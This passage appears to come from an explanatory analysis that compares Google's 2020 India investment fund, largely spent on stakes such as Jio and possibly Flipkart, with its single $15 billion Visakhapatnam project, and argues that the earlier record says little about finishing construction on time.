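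Google had therefore committed up to $5.5 billion, more than half the fund, within 18 months. In 2024 it also agreed to invest about $350 million in the online retailer Flipkart, though it is less clear whether that money came from the fund. Including Flipkart, the large deals total about $5.85 billion.

The total could be higher, because Google also bought smaller stakes in start-ups and said the fund would pay for partnerships and infrastructure. Google does not appear to have published a complete account. The seven years end in July 2027, so it has not yet missed its deadline.

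The fund is good evidence that Google will follow through on an announcement to invest billions of dollars in India, but much weaker evidence that it can finish a construction project on time. Buying shares requires a willing seller and regulatory approval, and Google completed the Jio payment in about four months. At Visakhapatnam it needs builders, power lines and permits, most of them from other organisations.

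The 2020 pledge was also easier to meet because Google could choose among many companies and kinds of spending. If one deal failed, it could put the money into another. The $15 billion is for a single project, so Google has no comparable substitute if work at Visakhapatnam falls behind.
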